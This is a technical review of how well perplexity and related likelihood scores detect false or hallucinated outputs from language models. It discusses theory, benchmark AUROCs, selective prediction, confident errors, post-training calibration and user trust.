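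They tested the prediction on Gemma 3 4B, a small language model from Google, by asking it to copy a string of 0s and the same string with a 1 at the end. As the strings got longer, the model's output probabilities for the two inputs became more alike. Its probability of copying the 0s stayed high for most lengths, but its probability of copying the final 1 correctly collapsed, and the two log-perplexities moved closer together. The results were noisy because Gemma has a much larger vocabulary than the theory assumes and sometimes predicted the end of the line or of its turn too early. A small transformer trained only on copying showed the same trends. These tests used one pair of patterns, so they illustrate the theorem but don't show how often such failures occur in ordinary text.

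A miscopied string is not a false statement, so the theorem doesn't establish how truth affects perplexity. Even without the theorem, we can see that averaging dilutes a single error in factual text. Suppose a biography of 200 tokens has an average surprisal of 1 bit per token, and replacing the year of birth with a wrong one raises that token's surprisal from 1 bit to 7. The average rises to 1.03 bits, and the perplexity from 2 to about 2.04. Ordinary differences in style between two true biographies could easily change perplexity more. A score for the year alone would show the change much more clearly, provided the model gave the wrong year a low probability.

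### Accuracy and confidence

Developers also use perplexity to choose between models, by measuring how surprising each one finds the correct answers. Veličković and colleagues show that the more accurate model can lose this comparison. They consider questions with two possible answers and a model that always gives its chosen answer the same probability *c*, its confidence. If it is right on a share *a* of the questions, its log-perplexity is

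$$-a \ln c \;-\; (1-a)\ln(1-c)$$

The first term covers the questions it gets right, and the second covers those it gets wrong, where the correct answer received only 1 − *c*.

| Accuracy | Confidence | Log-perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 85% | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| 85% | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.60 | 0.55 |

A model with 80% accuracy and a confidence of 0.80 has a lower average log loss than one with 85% accuracy and a confidence of 0.99. On the 15% of questions that the second model gets wrong, it gives the correct answer a probability of only 0.01, so each of these mistakes has a log loss of 4.6. With a confidence of 0.99, it would need an accuracy of about 89.3% to match the first model. Too little confidence also increases the loss, and the model with 90% accuracy does worse than the one with 80% for this reason.

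This isn't necessarily a defect, because log-perplexity rewards calibration, as the Brier score does. For a given accuracy, log-perplexity is lowest when confidence equals accuracy. Someone who will act on a model's stated probabilities may reasonably prefer the 80% model, but perplexity can mislead someone who will see only the answers and so should prefer the more accurate model.

The calculation is about predictive accuracy and the choice between models. It doesn't show whether a single model's less surprising outputs are more often true. Each model in the table gives all its answers the same probability, so its confidence can't separate the right ones from the wrong ones. For factual questions, too, a lower average perplexity on true answers doesn't establish that a model gives more true answers.

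Veličković and colleagues looked for such reversals in a transformer that learned to tell whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s. They trained it on strings of up to 16 symbols and saved a copy every 100 steps. Across these copies, log-perplexity and accuracy had a correlation of −0.94 on new strings of similar length, so lower perplexity went with higher accuracy. On strings of 128 symbols, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate copy had one of the highest perplexities.

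## How well likelihood scores detect false outputs in experiments

The theorems show that probability can fail as a test of truth, but not how often it fails on the answers models give. To measure this, researchers ask a model many questions, label each answer true or false, and check whether the false answers have higher perplexity. On average they do, but the two groups overlap so much that perplexity is a weak detector. Most AUROCs in these experiments are between 0.55 and 0.80, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

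### Perplexity on different tasks

The broadest comparison is *OpenHalDet*, which applies 16 detectors to answers from four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Its 17 datasets range from trivia questions to code and calls to software tools. It tests every detector on the same answers and labels. Earlier studies each chose their own models, prompts and datasets, so it was hard to tell whether a better result came from a better detector. The table gives the AUROC of perplexity.

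| Task | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering (8 datasets) | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Answers based on retrieved documents | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Summaries | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Mathematics | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Science problems | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Computer code | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Tool calls | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
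| Multilingual reading | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Average over all 17 datasets | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

For three of the four models, perplexity detects false outputs best on tool calls. On several of the summary and science results, it is close to chance. Wording may explain part of the difference. A tool call has to follow a fixed format, so most of its surprisal should come from the choice of tool and settings. A good summary can be worded in many ways, and its perplexity depends heavily on which wording the model used.

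The average for question answering combines datasets with very different results. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, perplexity scored 0.91 on TriviaQA but only 0.62 on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions. It also did worse on TruthfulQA for the other three models. We would expect this if people repeat some falsehoods so often that models assign them high probability.

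In both model families, perplexity had a higher average AUROC for the larger of the two models in the table, but the gain didn't continue when *OpenHalDet* tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on seven of the datasets. On those seven, perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.72 for the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.74 for the 8-billion-parameter model.

Some of these figures are less certain than they look. One of the two coding datasets has only 33 test answers, and the 95% confidence interval for perplexity on the smallest model runs from 0.30 to 0.77. *OpenHalDet* also uses the test answers to decide whether a high or a low score counts as suspect, and none of its AUROCs is below 0.5. A worthless score should have an AUROC below 0.5 about half the time, and reversing it in those cases makes it nearly always look slightly useful. With 10 test answers of one kind and 23 of the other,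 a worthless score would have an average AUROC of about 0.59 after reversal. Reversing a score can also hide failures like the one with negated statements, where the likelier statements were mostly false.

*OpenHalDet* groups its detectors by what they need from the model. Black-box detectors use only its text, grey-box detectors also use its token probabilities, and white-box detectors use its internal activations. For the smallest Llama model, the three groups had nearly the same average score, at 0.661, 0.665 and 0.659 respectively. But the white-box detectors ranged from 0.57 to 0.75 on that model, and a white-box detector scored highest on every model. These top detectors, which are small classifiers trained on activations, scored between 0.75 and 0.78, or 0.05 to 0.11 above perplexity.

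Scoring 100 answers with perplexity took 4.5 seconds on one graphics processor. Semantic entropy, which measures the spread of meanings among several sampled answers, took 444 seconds because the model had to generate five extra answers to every question. Semantic entropy also had a lower average AUROC than perplexity on all four models.

### Using more of the entropy signal

Perplexity averages over a whole answer, so one very uncertain token can disappear among many certain ones. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* proposes a score that keeps more of this information. The calibrated entropy score starts from a reference collection of token entropies, ideally taken from answers known to be true. For a new answer, we find the share of reference entropies that are no higher than the answer's mean entropy, and the share that are no higher than its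 maximum entropy. The score is the geometric mean of the two shares:

$$\text{CES} = \sqrt{F(\text{mean entropy}) \times F(\text{maximum entropy})}$$

If the mean is higher than 60% of the reference values and the maximum is higher than 95% of them, the score is √(0.60 × 0.95), or about 0.75.

The experiment tested ten models on eight question-answering datasets, with about 500 answers for each of the 80 model-dataset pairs. Another language model labelled the answers, and in the median pair it judged 27% of them false. The researchers first pooled the token entropies from true answers and compared them with those from false answers. The two distributions differed significantly in 72 of the 80 pairs. After the researchers removed any difference in means, the distributions' shapes differed in all 80.

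This extra information hardly improved detection. The median AUROC was 0.653 for the calibrated score, 0.652 for perplexity and 0.562 for the length of the answer. The two findings are compatible, because a small difference can be detectable across thousands of pooled tokens but useless for judging one short answer. The differences were small, with the cumulative curves for true and false answers never more than 0.10 apart in the median pair.

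The perplexity results match those for mean token entropy to three decimal places in all 80 pairs, although the two are different measures. The "perplexity" column may actually report entropy. The researchers also built the reference collection from the same answers they tested on, which could only make the new score look better.

The paper proves that the calibrated score's two error rates, missed falsehoods and false alarms, fall exponentially as answers get longer. The proof assumes that the token entropies in an answer are independent draws from one distribution, and that the distribution for false answers has a higher mean and maximum. A false answer that the model gives confidently violates the second assumption. So does a long biography with one wrong date, since nearly all its tokens are the same as in a true biography. The experiment used short answers, so it provides no evidence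 that false outputs are easier to detect in long texts.

### What an AUROC of 0.70 means in practice

An AUROC of 0.70 sounds respectable, but its practical value depends on how many outputs are false. Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs and 100 of them are false. We set the threshold so that it wrongly flags 20% of the true outputs. To work out how many false ones it catches, assume that the scores of true and false outputs follow normal distributions with the same spread. An AUROC of 0.70 then means that the two averages are 0.74 standard deviations apart:

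$$d = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(0.70) \approx 0.74$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The threshold is 0.84 standard deviations above the average for true outputs, which is 0.10 above the average for false ones. About 46% of the false outputs lie above it. We catch 46 false outputs and wrongly flag 180 true ones, so only about one flag in five is correct. The table repeats the calculation for other AUROCs.

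| AUROC | Falsehoods caught, out of 100 | Share of flags that are right | False share of unflagged outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 25 | 12% | 9.4% |
| 0.65 | 38 | 18% | 7.9% |
| 0.70 | 46 | 20% | 7.0% |
| 0.83 | 69 | 28% | 4.1% |
| 0.90 | 83 | 32% | 2.3% |

At an AUROC of 0.70, a stricter threshold that flags only 5% of the true outputs catches 18 falsehoods, but 71% of the outputs it flags are still true.

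The same score could still help someone who has time to check only some of the outputs. Checking the 226 flagged outputs would turn up 46 falsehoods, compared with about 23 in a random sample of the same size. But reading only the unflagged outputs would reduce the error rate only from 10% to 7%.

Benchmarks can make a detector look more practical than it is, because their questions are often hard, which raises the share of false outputs. If 27% of outputs are false, as in the median pair above, then at the same threshold 46% of flagged outputs are actually false.

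### Declining to answer

A system can also use a score to decide whether to answer, which researchers call selective prediction. It answers when the score is below a threshold and declines otherwise. The developer chooses a target, such as 5% wrong answers, and uses a labelled sample to find the highest threshold that meets it.

In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tested this policy on four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using one set of general-knowledge questions and two medical sets. They scored answers by average surprisal per token, which ranks answers exactly as perplexity does, by semantic entropy, and by an estimate of semantic entropy that takes less computation. With the model Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, none of these scores could bring the error rate down to 15% while the system still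 answered a worthwhile share of the questions. When they tuned a threshold to a stricter target, the error rate on new questions stayed well above that target.

A few false answers can be among the model's most confident. Tightening the confidence threshold then removes true answers and leaves those false ones in place. AUROC can be high despite this problem because it averages over all pairs of true and false answers, with no extra weight for the most confident answers.

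Two scores with similar AUROCs can differ in whether they let a system meet an error target. Suppose there are 70 true answers and 30 false ones. Score A gives its lowest value to 40 true answers and 10 false ones, a middle value to the other 30 true answers, and its highest value to the other 20 false ones. Its AUROC is 0.76. The best threshold accepts the 80 answers with the lowest and middle values, of which 12.5% are false. A stricter threshold accepts only the 50 with the lowest value, of which 20% are false, so the system can't meet a 5% target except by never answering. Score B gives its lowest value to 37 true answers and one higher value to everything else. Its AUROC is also 0.76, but it lets the system answer 37 questions without error.

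Phillips and colleagues got closer to strict targets by combining each score with a probe trained to predict whether the answer would be correct. This helped in most cases, but not reliably with semantic entropy on the hardest medical questions.

### Finding errors in longer texts

In *HalluEntity*, Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) tested whether token probabilities can locate the errors in biographies that mix true and false statements. They divided 157 ChatGPT biographies from the FActScore data into 18,785 short units, such as "American" or "December 18, 1949". About 15% of the units were false. Seventeen other language models supplied the token probabilities, which the researchers averaged over each unit.

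Scores based only on the probability or entropy of individual tokens flagged too many units, because names and dates are hard to predict and so have high surprisal whether or not they are correct. Scores that also used context did better, and the choice of score mattered more than the size of the model.

Rare errors were the hardest to find. The usual summary here is F1, which combines precision (the share of flags that are right) with recall (the share of errors flagged):

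$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

In biographies where fewer than 10% of the units were false, every method had an F1 of around 0.2. This is hardly better than flagging every unit as false, which would have a recall of 1 and a precision of just under 0.1 at best, for an F1 of up to 0.18.

Yeh and colleagues found that 9% of the first six words of a sentence were false, compared with 36% of the last six. The scores also tended to be overconfident near the end of a sentence, where the model has more context, including its own earlier mistakes.

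For whole texts, the evidence is more discouraging. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) compares perplexity with FActScore, the share of a text's claims that a source supports. The researchers trained two versions of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. They trained one version normally and the other with differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit any single passage's influence on the model. Both versions then wrote short articles from titles alone.

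On science topics, the private version often had lower perplexity, but its average FActScore was also lower, at 53.6% compared with 56.1%. Choosing between the two by perplexity would therefore often have favored the less accurate one. Ramesh and colleagues also plotted perplexity against FActScore and saw no correlation, with many low-perplexity texts scoring badly for accuracy. They give no correlation coefficient, so a weak relationship could still exist. Averaging may explain the result, since each score covers a whole article of about 80 words and ten claims.

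### A model's own errors and planted ones

Some tests of likelihood scores use planted errors, which researchers make by changing a word in a true sentence. Planted errors are usually easier to detect than a model's own errors, which appear in its output because the model gave them a fairly high probability. A planted error doesn't come from the model, so the model may well give it a low probability.

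Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a question a probability of 0.6, one popular wrong answer 0.3, and ten other wrong answers 0.01 each. If we plant an error by picking one of the eleven wrong answers at random, its average probability is about 0.04. If we instead sample answers from the model and keep only the errors, about three quarters of them are the popular wrong answer, and the average probability of all the errors kept is about 0.23. The model's own errors are therefore about six times as probable, on average, as the planted ones.

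The difference is greater under greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs the most probable token. With a one-token answer, the model can be wrong only if it assigns the wrong answer at least as much probability as the right one. Greedy decoding also removes the errors that perplexity catches most easily, which occur when random sampling picks an answer to which the model assigned a low probability. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* uses greedy decoding throughout and calls it the hardest setting for detectors based on entropy.

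This may partly explain why likelihood did so well on Marks and Tegmark's plain statements about cities and so much worse on models' own answers. The tasks also differ in other ways, so we can't say how much of the gap comes from the errors being planted. *HalluEntity* falls between the two kinds of test. Its errors came from a real model, but other models computed their probabilities, so the errors hadn't been selected for being likely under the scoring models.

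### Labels that reward the wrong thing

An experiment also needs a way to decide which answers are false. Many studies have compared each answer with a reference answer using ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap designed for summaries. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even if other words come between them, and combines precision and recall as F1 does. A common rule is to call an answer false if its score is below 0.3.

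This rule can mislabel simple answers. Suppose the reference answer is "Canberra" and a model replies "The capital of Australia is Canberra". Only one of the reply's six words matches, so precision is 1/6, recall is 1 and ROUGE-L is 0.29, which leads the rule to label a correct answer false. If the reference is "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and the model replies "Sydney is the capital of Australia", five of the six words match, so ROUGE-L is 0.83 and the rule labels the reply true.

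In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) collected answers from two open models on three question-answering datasets and labelled them twice, once with ROUGE-L and once with GPT-4o-mini as a judge. Three people also checked 200 of the answers. GPT-4o-mini had an F1 score of 0.83 against their verdicts, and ROUGE-L had 0.57. The researchers deliberately included many answers in those 200 on which the two methods disagreed, so ROUGE-L would probably do better on a random sample.

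| Perplexity's AUROC | ROUGE-L labels | Judge's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, NQ-Open | 0.709 | 0.700 |
| Llama, SQuAD | 0.703 | 0.687 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 0.733 | 0.789 |
| Mistral, NQ-Open | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Mistral, SQuAD | 0.516 | 0.500 |
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 0.843 | 0.627 |

The largest drop was for Mistral on NQ-Open, a set of real Google search queries. Janiak and colleagues report it as 45.9%, but they divide by the lower figure. As a share of the original 0.852, the drop is 31%. Guessing gives 0.5, so perplexity lost about three quarters of its advantage over guessing. For Llama, changing the labels made little difference on average, so overlap labels don't always inflate perplexity's score.

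Such labels can mislead because they depend on answer length. With a one-word reference, even a correct answer scores below 0.3 on ROUGE-L once it has six words. Longer answers are then more likely to be labelled false, so any score that varies with length will seem to detect falsehood. Janiak and colleagues found that simple measures based on answer length often matched or beat elaborate detectors such as semantic entropy. Length did much less well in the experiment with 80 pairs, which used a judge's labels, but its median of 0.562 was still above guessing. A new detector should therefore at least perform better than a word count.

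Perplexity also detected false answers better when Janiak and colleagues showed Llama five examples of the expected kind of answer. Its average AUROC, measured against the judge's labels, rose from 0.725 to 0.784. The examples may have helped by making the answers more uniform, which would leave fewer differences in wording to affect perplexity.

Judges mislabel some answers too. If half the answers are false and a judge mislabels a random 10% of each kind, even a perfect detector will have a measured AUROC of only 0.90. Studies also differ on refusals. Janiak and colleagues count them as hallucinations, whereas *OpenHalDet* leaves them out. If a model often replies "I don't know" with high probability, perplexity would look like a worse detector when refusals count as hallucinations than when they are left out.

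### Which models the experiments cover

Most of this evidence comes from small open models, because anyone can run them and read every token probability. The most capable model tested is GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025 and which is far behind the best models of late 2026. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* tested it and three smaller OpenAI models through an interface that returned the 20 most probable tokens at each position. The calibrated entropy score did about as well on these four models, with a median AUROC of 0.67, as on the six open ones, where the median was 0.64.

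Some commercial providers return no token probabilities. Outsiders can then score the text only with a different model, as Yeh and colleagues did with ChatGPT's biographies. That score measures how improbable the text is under the second model, which may lack information the first model has or share its errors.

Better models also make detection harder in one respect, because false outputs become rarer. If 2% of outputs are false, a score with an AUROC of 0.70 that wrongly flags 20% of true outputs still catches 46% of the false ones, but fewer than one in twenty of the outputs it flags are false.

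## False answers given with high probability

Some of a language model's most confident answers are false, and a likelihood threshold strict enough to reject them would also reject many true answers. The model may have firmly learned a wrong answer, for example because people often repeat a misconception. A change of prompt can also make it answer incorrectly a question it otherwise gets right. Post-training can raise its confidence in everything it writes, including false answers.

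### Popular misconceptions

Lin and colleagues designed TruthfulQA to provoke imitative falsehoods, their term for false answers that a model gives high probability because people often write them. Suppose nine out of ten replies to "What happens if you break a mirror?" mention seven years of bad luck. A small model that has learned this pattern poorly might give that answer a probability of 0.4. A larger model that predicts text better should come closer to 0.9 and so give the false answer more often.

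The 2021 results fitted this account. The largest models were generally the least truthful, although larger models did better on ordinary trivia questions of the same form. Lin and colleagues had dropped many questions that the largest GPT-3 model answered correctly, which makes that model look worse than it was, but truthfulness also fell as size increased in other model families.

The finding is now mostly of historical interest. The questions and answers have been public for five years, so a current model may have been trained on them, and a high score wouldn't show that it has stopped repeating misconceptions in general. Researchers still use the questions to test detectors such as perplexity.

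Machine Learning for Science (2026) describes a test of health questions in which chatbots did worst on nutrition and athletic performance, where online advice conflicts and good evidence is scarcer. Reviewers rated 32% of the answers to open-ended questions highly problematic, compared with 7% for closed questions. PsyPost's *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test returning inaccurate and fabricated advice*, which seems to cover the same test, adds that the chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer. Misinformation about those subjects is also common, so the amount of false text can't be the whole explanation. It may matter more that many reliable sources repeat the same correct statements about vaccines, while even careful writers disagree about diets. The test didn't measure probabilities, so it doesn't show whether a likelihood threshold would have caught the bad answers.

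### Wrong answers that survive repetition

A model can also assign high probability to a wrong answer that isn't a well-known misconception. One possible reason is that, under Guo and Li's theory, a model without enough memory for arbitrary facts should score some false claims as highly as true ones.

*From Denoising Dynamics to Endpoint Uncertainty in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) measured how common stable errors are in diffusion models, which refine a whole text over several steps instead of writing it from left to right. It ran each question 20 times and computed how concentrated the answers were, both within a run and across runs. Concentrated answers were more likely to be correct. But in 78 cases, both measures were high and the most common answer was wrong. These cases made up 13.4% of all errors, and in 77 of them all 20 runs gave the same wrong answer, so asking again would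 not have exposed the mistake.

On 12 of the questions, at least two models failed in this way. That suggests a shared cause, such as a misconception in the training text or a mistake in the benchmark's answer key. An answer key is most suspect when several models all disagree with it.

### Known answers that a prompt overrides

A confident error doesn't always mean the model lacks the right answer. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *HACK* with three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using questions from TriviaQA and real Google queries from Natural Questions. Each model answered every question six times, once by greedy decoding and five times by random sampling, and an answer counted as known if all six replies matched the reference. About 66% of the answers in TriviaQA and 31% in Natural Questions met this standard. On almost all the other questions, none of the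 six replies matched.

Simhi and colleagues then asked the known questions again with different prompts. Some prompts included an instruction to be accurate, some were phrased as if by a hesitant user, and some described two students who only needed to pass a test. The models now answered between 3.7% and 13.9% of the known questions wrongly, depending on the model, dataset and type of prompt. For example, Mistral had correctly placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean, but placed it in the Pacific when asked for replies "entirely grounded in facts and precision".

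The test for knowledge is fairly lenient. The random samples used a temperature of 0.5, which squares each token's probability and rescales the results to add up to 1, favouring likelier tokens. If a model gives the right one-word answer a probability of 0.7 and a wrong one 0.3, the right answer's chance at this temperature rises to 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.84, and the model gets all six replies right 43% of the time. For some of the "known" answers, the model may therefore have also given a wrong answer a substantial probability.

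Some independent evidence suggests that the label marks a real difference between questions. Simhi and colleagues computed the average difference between a model's internal activations on right and wrong answers, then added a multiple of it to the activations while the model was answering. This corrected between 13% and 21% of the errors on known TriviaQA questions, but less than 8% of the errors on questions the model had failed six times. An adjustment of this kind can do little if the model doesn't contain the right answer.

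To find out how many of the errors on known questions were confident, they used three measures of certainty:

- the probability of the answer's first token;
- the gap between that probability and the next most probable token's;
- semantic entropy, which is low when sampled answers agree in meaning.

The threshold for each measure was the one that best separated right answers from wrong ones, using equal numbers of both. Between 9% and 43% of the errors on known questions counted as certain, depending on the model, dataset and measure. The table gives the shares for Mistral before post-training (base) and after it (instruct).

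| Measure of certainty | TriviaQA, base | TriviaQA, instruct | Natural Questions, base | Natural Questions, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probability | 17.6% | 22.4% | 39.6% | 28.7% |
| Gap between top two tokens | 18.1% | 21.8% | 42.1% | 27.2% |
| Semantic entropy | 11.2% | 22.8% | 20.0% | 31.2% |

These are shares of errors, not of all answers. With realistic prompts, the Mistral base model answered about 5% of the known questions in TriviaQA and 9% of those in Natural Questions incorrectly. Multiplying these rates by the first-token shares gives confident errors on roughly 1% and 4% of known questions. A casual user might not notice errors this rare, but they matter to someone who relies on a threshold to remove most errors.

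Some confident errors also recur when the prompt changes. Simhi and colleagues compared two kinds of prompt and found that the sets of confidently wrong answers overlapped more than random sets of errors of the same size. For the Mistral base model on Natural Questions, with confidence measured by first-token probability, the overlap (the questions in both sets divided by the questions in either) was 41% for confident errors and 14% for random ones. Noise in the confidence scores would not produce this pattern.

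*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, found similar shares, from 10% to 40%. It used the prompt about two students and another that sounded like a child asking for help with a school project. It also compared two sizes of one model, Gemma. The version with 27 billion parameters gave wrong answers with about the same certainty as the one with 9 billion, and sometimes slightly more.

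### Confidence after post-training

Post-training makes the raw probabilities harder to interpret. About 20% of the Mistral base model's errors on known questions had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruct version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9. Simhi and colleagues note that this agrees with OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which also found poor calibration after post-training.

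Yet post-training doesn't always raise the share of confident errors in the table. By first-token probability on Natural Questions, the share falls from 39.6% to 28.7%, probably because each model has its own threshold. If post-training raises the scores of right and wrong answers together, a new threshold can offset much of the change, just as relabelling scores can repair calibration without affecting AUROC. Someone who kept the base model's threshold of 0.5 after post-training would accept many more wrong answers. Post-training therefore clearly makes calibration worse, but these results don't establish that it makes right and wrong answers harder to separate.

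Recent models can also be badly overconfident when they state their confidence in words. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six frontier models to match answers to the ages of the people who wrote them. Guessing would get one of three matches right on average. Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better, but three other models, including Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4, averaged between 0.69 and 1.05 correct matches while stating average confidence of 73% to 88%. One of the six models got every match wrong in 24 of 42 sessions, compared with about 14 expected from guessing, and seems to have followed a consistent but mistaken rule. The task is narrow, and a model's stated confidence isn't the likelihood it assigns to its answer. The experiment also included no base models, so it can't show that post-training caused the overconfidence.

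### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

If ordinary post-training leaves a model overconfident, developers could train it specifically to recognise when it will be wrong. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) tried this with ten small open models on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. Before answering, each model had to predict the probability it would give to the correct option. Without training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with that probability (0.04). After training, predictions from a probe on the models' internal activations had an average correlation of 0.73 with it, even though the test questions covered different topics from the training questions.

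This is a large improvement, but accuracy is not the only thing the predictions could be following. Yax and colleagues also measured how concentrated each model's answers were. If *H* is the entropy of the probabilities over the *M* options, the concentration is

$$C = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M}$$

Concentration is 0 when all the options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability. Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. The entropy is about 0.24 bits out of a possible 2, so the concentration is 1 − 0.24/2 = 0.88. The accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is correct and 0.01 if it is wrong, but the concentration is 0.88 either way. Estimating the model's accuracy from its concentration would therefore work well on most questions and fail on exactly those where the model gives a wrong answer high probability.

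On medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's trained predictions of its own accuracy correlated more strongly with concentration (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). They were close to its true accuracy when it reliably chose the right option, but far too high on many questions where it reliably chose a wrong one. The model never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of guessing among four options, although its true accuracy on many questions was lower.

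In arithmetic, the same model's predictions showed the opposite pattern, with a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with concentration. Yax and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the arithmetic test and training questions, which was much greater than the similarity between, say, ophthalmology and other branches of medicine. To check, they took models trained on arithmetic and tested them on questions about science and medicine. The predictions then followed concentration more closely than accuracy. Across individual questions, too, the predictions followed accuracy less and concentration more as the questions became less similar to the training data.

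So a model can learn which kinds of familiar question it tends to get wrong, much as an outside observer could by marking its answers. On unfamiliar subjects it relies more on how firmly it favours one option. This is reasonable, because a competent model usually favours the right option, but it gives little protection against a firmly learned error. The two signals overlap a good deal, so we can't conclude that the predictions carry no other information about accuracy on new subjects. Yax and colleagues also tested only small models that answered without written reasoning, and larger models that reason first may do better.

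### Readers and fluent answers

Most chatbot users never see a probability. They judge an answer partly by its wording, which can lead to errors much like those of a detector that relies on perplexity. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports on a Penn State University study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar. The more conversational a chatbot was, the more people trusted it, even when its information was what the researchers called "ridiculously wrong". They attribute this to conversational style weakening people's usual expectation that machines lack intuition and judgment. Tools for checking the information made people more sceptical.

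Psychologists have long known of a related bias called the truth effect, which makes people more inclined to judge a statement true if it is easy to take in, for instance because they have encountered it before or the print is clear. Vidotto (2026), in *Plausibility, Persuasion, and Truth*, lists this effect among the reasons language models can seem designed to deceive. The bias may do little harm where clear writing tends to come from careful writers, but ease of reading is a worse guide to truth with chatbots, which write true and false answers in the same polished style.

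The Penn State result doesn't directly test the truth effect, because a friendly manner is different from ease of reading. Low perplexity doesn't guarantee easy reading either. PsyPost reports that all the chatbots in the health test wrote at a "difficult" level suited to college students. They also sounded confident throughout and declined to answer only two of 250 prompts, so their wording gave readers few cues for spotting the bad advice.

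If a confidence score shown beside an answer comes from the model's own probabilities, a firmly learned error will get a high score, which could mislead even a reader who interprets the score correctly. Augenstein (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, studied such displays through interviews, a survey of 1,000 people and an experiment with 5,151. Scores and source links changed people's first impressions of whether an answer was accurate, but the effect disappeared once they learned whether it was correct. People also disagreed about what a confidence score meant.

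## Scores that compare likelihoods, self-judgments or meanings

Perplexity depends on an answer's topic, wording and length as well as on whether it is true. If we compare two probabilities that topic, wording and length affect equally, much of that influence should cancel. Instead of scoring the answer's words, some methods ask the model whether the answer is true, and others sample several answers and check whether they mean the same thing.

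### Surprisingly likely answers

Some answers are likely whatever the question. If someone asks which Dutch city has the headquarters of the Dutch government, the answer is The Hague, but people write about Amsterdam far more often. Goel (2023), in *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models*, uses this example and proposes dividing an answer's probability given the question by its probability without it:

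$$\tau(r, q) = \frac{P(r \mid q)}{P(r \mid \text{"?"})}$$

Here *r* is the answer, *q* is the question, and a lone question mark stands in for the missing question. Suppose a model gives Amsterdam a probability of 0.5 after the question and 0.05 after the question mark, and gives The Hague 0.4 and 0.002. The ratios are 10 and 200, so The Hague scores higher. The idea comes from schemes for paying people to report honestly when nobody can check their reports, which reward answers that are more common than expected.

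Goel tested the ratio on TruthfulQA, which supplies several true and false answers to each question. The answer with the highest probability under LLaMA-2 70B was true for 37% of the questions, and the answer with the highest ratio was true for 58%. Choosing answers by probability divided by the number of tokens raised accuracy to 51%, so much of the gain may come from removing the effect of length. With the older GPT-2 XL, the ratio raised accuracy from 36% to 52%, but correcting for length made no difference.

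A score of 58% is less impressive than it sounds. About 46% of the listed answers are true, so random guessing would do better than always choosing the most probable answer. Lin and colleagues wrote the questions to elicit probable falsehoods, which favours any rule that avoids probable answers. Goel recognises this problem and also tried two tests of everyday reasoning, where the ratio usually helped a little and almost never hurt.

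The ratio did badly on some kinds of question. LLaMA-2 7B's accuracy fell from 86% to 29% on logical questions, such as "Are all real numbers real numbers?", and from 75% to 8% on questions about misinformation. The benchmark's correct answer to many of the misinformation questions is "I have no comment", which is about as likely after any question, so its ratio is never high. Very rare answers can also get a high ratio by accident. If "Delft" had a probability of 0.01 after the question about the Dutch government and 0.00002 after the question mark alone, its ratio of 500 would be higher than The Hague's. Goel suggests requiring a minimum probability given the question, but someone has to choose that minimum.

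Bayes' rule explains what the ratio measures. If the denominator is the answer's overall probability, then

$$\frac{P(r \mid q)}{P(r)} = \frac{P(q \mid r)}{P(q)},$$

so for a given question, the ratio ranks answers by how strongly they point back to that question. This is a measure of relevance, and a false answer can be just as relevant as a true one. The logarithm of the ratio is known as pointwise mutual information, which Holtzman and colleagues had already used to reduce competition between wordings.

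### Perplexity given evidence

A likelihood score can also draw on facts that the model never learned. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Few-Shot Fact-Checking via Perplexity*, put a passage of evidence before a claim and compute the perplexity of the claim's tokens alone, given that passage. A claim that agrees with the evidence should have a lower perplexity. They use 2, 10 or 50 labelled claims to choose a threshold, and count every claim below it as supported. Even without evidence, GPT-2 gave "Washing hands prevents the spread of diseases" a perplexity of 97, compared with 201 for "Washing hands helps the spread of diseases".

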